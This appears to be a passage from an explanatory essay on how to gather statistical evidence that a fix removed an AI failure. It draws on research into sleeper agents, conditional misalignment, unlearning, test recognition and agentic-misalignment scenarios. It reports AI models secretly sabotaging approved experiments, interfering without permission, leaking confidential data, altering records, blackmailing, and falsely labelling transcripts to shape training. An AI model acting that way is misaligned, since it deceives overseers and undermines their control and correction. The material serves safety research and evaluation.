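
Most evidence for a fix comes from tests in which no failure occurred. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

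The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the developer in the running example removes the defective reward and tests the repair on a research model trained without reused outputs. That model still fails once per 1,000 prompts, but 300 runs will show no failure 74% of the time. The released model, whose training data do include reused outputs, fails five times as often. A million more runs of the research model would measure its failure rate precisely but would not show the released model's rate. Testing the released model would be much better, though even then 300 runs would show no failure 22% of the time.

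Runs are also rarely independent. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's 2025 safety report for the model, describes about 52,000 prompts designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing a user for a crime. Half the runs used extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers. The model acted deceptively twice without extended thinking and never with it. If the 26,000 clean runs were independent, the upper bound on the rate of deception with extended thinking would be about 1 in 8,700.

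But Anthropic later described a closely related set of tests as many similar variants of three core scenarios. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same cluster. If we assume, for illustration, three clusters and a correlation of only 0.01, 26,000 runs give as much information as about 300 independent ones, and the bound returns to 1%. Adding more variants of the same three scenarios would hardly lower it.

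Testing usually misses very rare failures. Anthropic points out that a model answers far more requests after release than before it. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, a test of 52,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of missing it, but a hundred million requests will produce about 100 failures.

### Repeating the failure, then changing the test

The first check is to reproduce the original failure, then repeat the same test with the fix in place. The developer should also run the unrepaired model alongside, because if that model no longer fails either, the test has changed. Settings that look irrelevant can affect the result. The compiler bug behind some of Claude's bad answers in 2025 depended on batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, so a test at another batch size could have shown no failure with the bug still present.

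If a model passes when the original test is repeated, the developer may have dealt with only that one example. The next check is therefore a held-out test, unlike anything used to design or train the fix. Training on near-copies of the blackmail tests improved Claude's scores on those tests but not on a broader automated assessment. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

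A held-out test can also lose its value even if nobody deliberately trains on it. Anthropic could be sure that the models in its experiments had never read about the blackmail scenario, because it had pretrained them before publishing the scenario. Newer models may well have read about it, because many articles have described Claude's blackmail.

### Changing what the factor combines with

A factor causes a failure only in combination with certain other conditions, called its causal complement. If a test doesn't include those conditions, the model will pass whether or not the factor has been removed, so the developer should vary the topic, format, instructions and length of the task.

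In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic created this problem on purpose. They trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared in the prompt, then gave them ordinary safety training. The models still misbehaved when the cue was present. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

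Those researchers planted the cue themselves. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that cues can also form by accident, through methods that developers use to prevent misbehaviour. They mixed examples of good chat behaviour into the insecure code that had produced emergent misalignment in earlier models. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. When the prompt asked for the answer in a format resembling code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code.

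In a similar experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were harmful. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a question that mentioned a fishing trip.

Giving the model the good examples after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 good examples, the failure rate was near zero on ordinary questions and about 0.4% in the coding format. At that rate, an investigator who already knew to use the coding format would still need about 730 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

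Dubiński and colleagues also cast doubt on one of the controls in the original work, the models trained on insecure code with a benign educational purpose. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The benign purpose had therefore confined the effect in GPT-4.1 to certain prompts. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect even with the framing.

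An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues bears on the Grok incident. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that told it to be malicious. Developers use this technique, called inoculation prompting, to tie bad behaviour to an instruction that they will later leave out. The researchers then tested the model with other system prompts. It gave misaligned answers especially often under one that closely resembled the lines xAI had blamed for Grok's posts. That prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. This is good evidence that whether such lines cause harm can depend on how a model was trained, though it doesn't show what happened inside Grok.

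A developer who knows which training data led to a failure can build test prompts from the topics and formats in those data. It also helps to vary how the prompts identify the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when given another name, and Anthropic found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions about its values differently when asked what "Claude" thinks rather than what "you" think.

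### Looking for another route

Even if a factor is completely removed, a second sufficient cause can still produce the failure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. The models knew little about the subject when answering from memory, but they did well when the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer. Filtering the pretraining data did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. A test without supplied passages would have missed this, which matters for any model that can search the web.

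Training examples can also be redundant with one another. Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget particular examples without retraining it from scratch. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that many of these methods remove the chosen example but leave the influence of similar ones. Even retraining from scratch without the example can leave that influence in place. OpenAI was therefore right to look for ogres and pigeons as well as goblins.

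The failures that remain after a fix are often the best lead to another cause. In the running example, five runs per 1,000 still fail without the defective reward. If those failures resemble passages in the reused outputs, that points directly to the other cause. A developer who reports only the drop from 35 to 5 has little reason to examine the remaining failures.

### Bringing back related training

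If a fix has only hidden a habit, a little related training may bring it back. The best measurements of this kind concern knowledge rather than habits. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a model that had unlearned a subject after training with one trained on data strictly filtered to exclude it. The researchers then taught both models the subject and measured how much training each needed to match a model that had never lost it. The model that had unlearned it needed at most 50 steps (13 million tokens), while the filtered model needed 350 (92 million tokens).

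O'Brien and colleagues found a larger gap. Their filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text also quickly broke those later safeguards but did not affect the filtered models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless data containing none of the forgotten material can help an unlearned model recover it. A business that adapts a repaired model to an ordinary task could undo the repair without noticing.

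These experiments need the filtered model as a control. Almost any model can learn a subject with training, so the return of the knowledge proves little on its own. If the unlearned model learns the subject much faster than the filtered model does, that suggests it had kept a trace of the knowledge.

However, a slow return does not prove that the trace is gone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data for several models. For some, they also interrupted pretraining at regular intervals with a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion weights, a model with filtering alone needed about 0.10 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model. Adding unlearning after pretraining raised this to 0.15 million, and adding the regular suppression raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering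 alone. The suppressed model had seen more medical text than the filtered one, so its slow relearning must reflect a resistance that the training created.

These token counts are not comparable with those of the other studies, because the models, subjects and thresholds differ. The ratios also should not be applied to blackmail, which requires no specialist knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that in models that handle both images and text, unlearning removes facts planted by fine-tuning much more quickly than facts from pretraining. A developer who tests a fix on a deliberately planted failure may therefore overestimate how well it will work on one that wasn't planted.

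In a related check on its blackmail fix, Anthropic ran reinforcement learning on smaller models. The models with improved alignment training stayed ahead of the others throughout, but the environments all targeted harmlessness, so this training was more likely to help than to cause a relapse. Defective environments that reward cheating would be a much harder test. Anthropic says it does not believe its methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in such environments.

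### New versions and real use

The developer has to repeat the checks for every new model, since new training can reintroduce the factor or add another. Average results are a poor guide to whether this has happened. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Claude Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated hacking exercise, but Anthropic also reported that its overall misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than an Opus model's.

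After release, the evidence comes from monitoring. If a monitor catches a share *s* of failures, zero alarms in *n* runs give a bound of 3/(*sn*) on the failure rate, so catching only half of the failures doubles the bound. The calculation also assumes that the monitor covered all the relevant runs. When Anthropic first searched for real attacks by its models, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the gap only while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

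### Claude's zero score on blackmail

Anthropic reports perfect scores on the blackmail test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (late 2025). The scores are a large improvement, but they are better evidence for some models than for others.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the blackmail test, so the test was not held out for them. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those later models were not trained on near-copies of the test, so their blackmail rates of zero are more convincing evidence that the cause was removed.

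The models may also have behaved well because they recognised the test. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the model as substantially more aligned than its predecessor. But in a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results of the blackmail tests and similar tests because Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a similar real situation.

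The evidence for Sonnet 4.5 is more direct. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for finding activity inside a model that corresponds to particular words. As Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being in a test, the rate at which the model threatened blackmail rose from 0% to about 7%, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

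In terms of causal pies, treating the situation as real seems to be one of the slices, and it was missing from the standard test. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains only part of the improvement. The Sonnet 4.5 system card reports that even in the worst case, with recognition of the test suppressed, the model was no more misaligned than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, and usually less. Switching off internal patterns can disturb a model in other ways, so 7% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real executive.

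The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

Anthropic has good evidence that the failure no longer appears on its current tests, but it explicitly declines to claim that nothing like it will happen in use. It says that the 0% for Opus 4.5 on those tests does not guarantee safety in every situation, and that its auditing cannot rule out scenarios in which the model would take catastrophic action on its own.

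### Failures outside the test

To look for such scenarios, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues wrote simulated workplaces and had an automated auditor play the other characters. They read the transcripts for harmful behaviour, and four kinds of failure stood out.

In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The Claude models never sabotaged it secretly, but they often interfered without permission and told the team. In another scenario, a company founder asks the agent to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. In a third, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors after management told it to drop the matter. When the system blocked the email, Claude gave evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a public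 question.

In the remaining scenario, the model reads a transcript in which another AI refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and has to label whether that AI followed its instructions. According to the prompt, transcripts labelled "non-compliant" will help train future models not to behave this way. Many Claude models labelled an obvious refusal as compliant.

The table shows results for four Claude models released after Haiku 4.5, with 20 runs for each of the first three rows and 90 for the last.

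| Behaviour | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfered with the experiment openly but without permission | 65% | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| Altered records to hide the payment | 40% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Sent confidential information outside the company | 5% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Gave a false label | 62% | 83% | 74% | 82% |

The third row leaves out cases like Opus 4.5's coaching, for which the researchers had no reliable automatic score. The zeros are also weak evidence, since zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

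The other figures need caution for the opposite reason, because the researchers were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. The rates therefore do not predict how often these failures happen in use, and they are a poor basis for ranking models. They do show that a model with a perfect blackmail score can still misbehave often in other scenarios.

The labelling experiment is the best of the four for studying causes, because the researchers changed one sentence and kept everything else the same. When they changed it to warn that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be the ones trained against, false labels from Opus 4.8 fell from 74% to 3%, so the stated consequence was a cause. The vagueness of the question was also a cause, because a stricter definition of compliance cut false labels from another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 86% to 7%. However, most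 of that model's answers then contained no valid label, usually because it refused to give one.

### The same failure or a different one?

None of this is blackmail, so it does not contradict the zero score. But Anthropic regards the blackmail test as representative of "a much broader failure in Claude's alignment". By that standard, some of the new results look like the same failure in a different setting.

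The fraud scenario is the weakest candidate. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues separate it from blackmail because a model that alters records at a founder's request is following a bad instruction, while a model that blackmails its employer is acting against its instructions. The remedy may also differ, since a model that misses the signs of fraud needs to notice them, but one that knowingly gives a false label has already seen the conflict.

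False labels and unauthorised interference are closer to blackmail. In each case the model disagrees with what its employer plans to do and acts on its own, though it could have refused openly. The motive is different, however, because models in the blackmail test were protecting an assigned goal or their own continued operation, while Claude in the labelling task was defending a refusal it considered morally right.

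Anthropic reduced blackmail largely by teaching Claude to reason from ethical principles. If stronger principles also make a model more willing to falsify a label for a good cause, the training removed one contributing factor to blackmail but added one to false labeling. Claude models gave false labels far more often than GPT-5.5 (11%) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (1%). But the researchers had chosen transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as morally important, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the training.

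Anthropic could test this directly and fairly easily by giving the labelling task to Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the ethical advice data. If the data increased false labels, the blackmail fix would be a contributing factor in the new failure. If the data reduced them, the two failures would probably share a cause that the fix had weakened but not removed. No difference would suggest that the two failures are largely separate.

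### When a narrow fix is worth having

A fix can be worthwhile even if it leaves the broader failure in place. Anthropic considers it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Blocking a trick that is currently spreading among users prevents harm, whether or not the model has other weaknesses.

Dubiński and colleagues defend imperfect fixes on similar grounds. The methods they studied often eliminated misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and also made it less frequent on prompts that contained the cue. In one of the exceptions, they used inoculation prompting to stop a model from adopting a planted persona. Without a system prompt, the rate at which the model adopted the persona fell from 31% to almost zero. When they restored the system prompt from the training, the rate was nearly 100%. A narrow fix can therefore make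 a failure much worse under conditions that the developer has not tested.

Training a model on blackmail scenarios also makes those scenarios less useful as a test, because a good score on them is then only weak evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour. The developer should therefore set aside different tests before training starts and not look at them while designing the fix.
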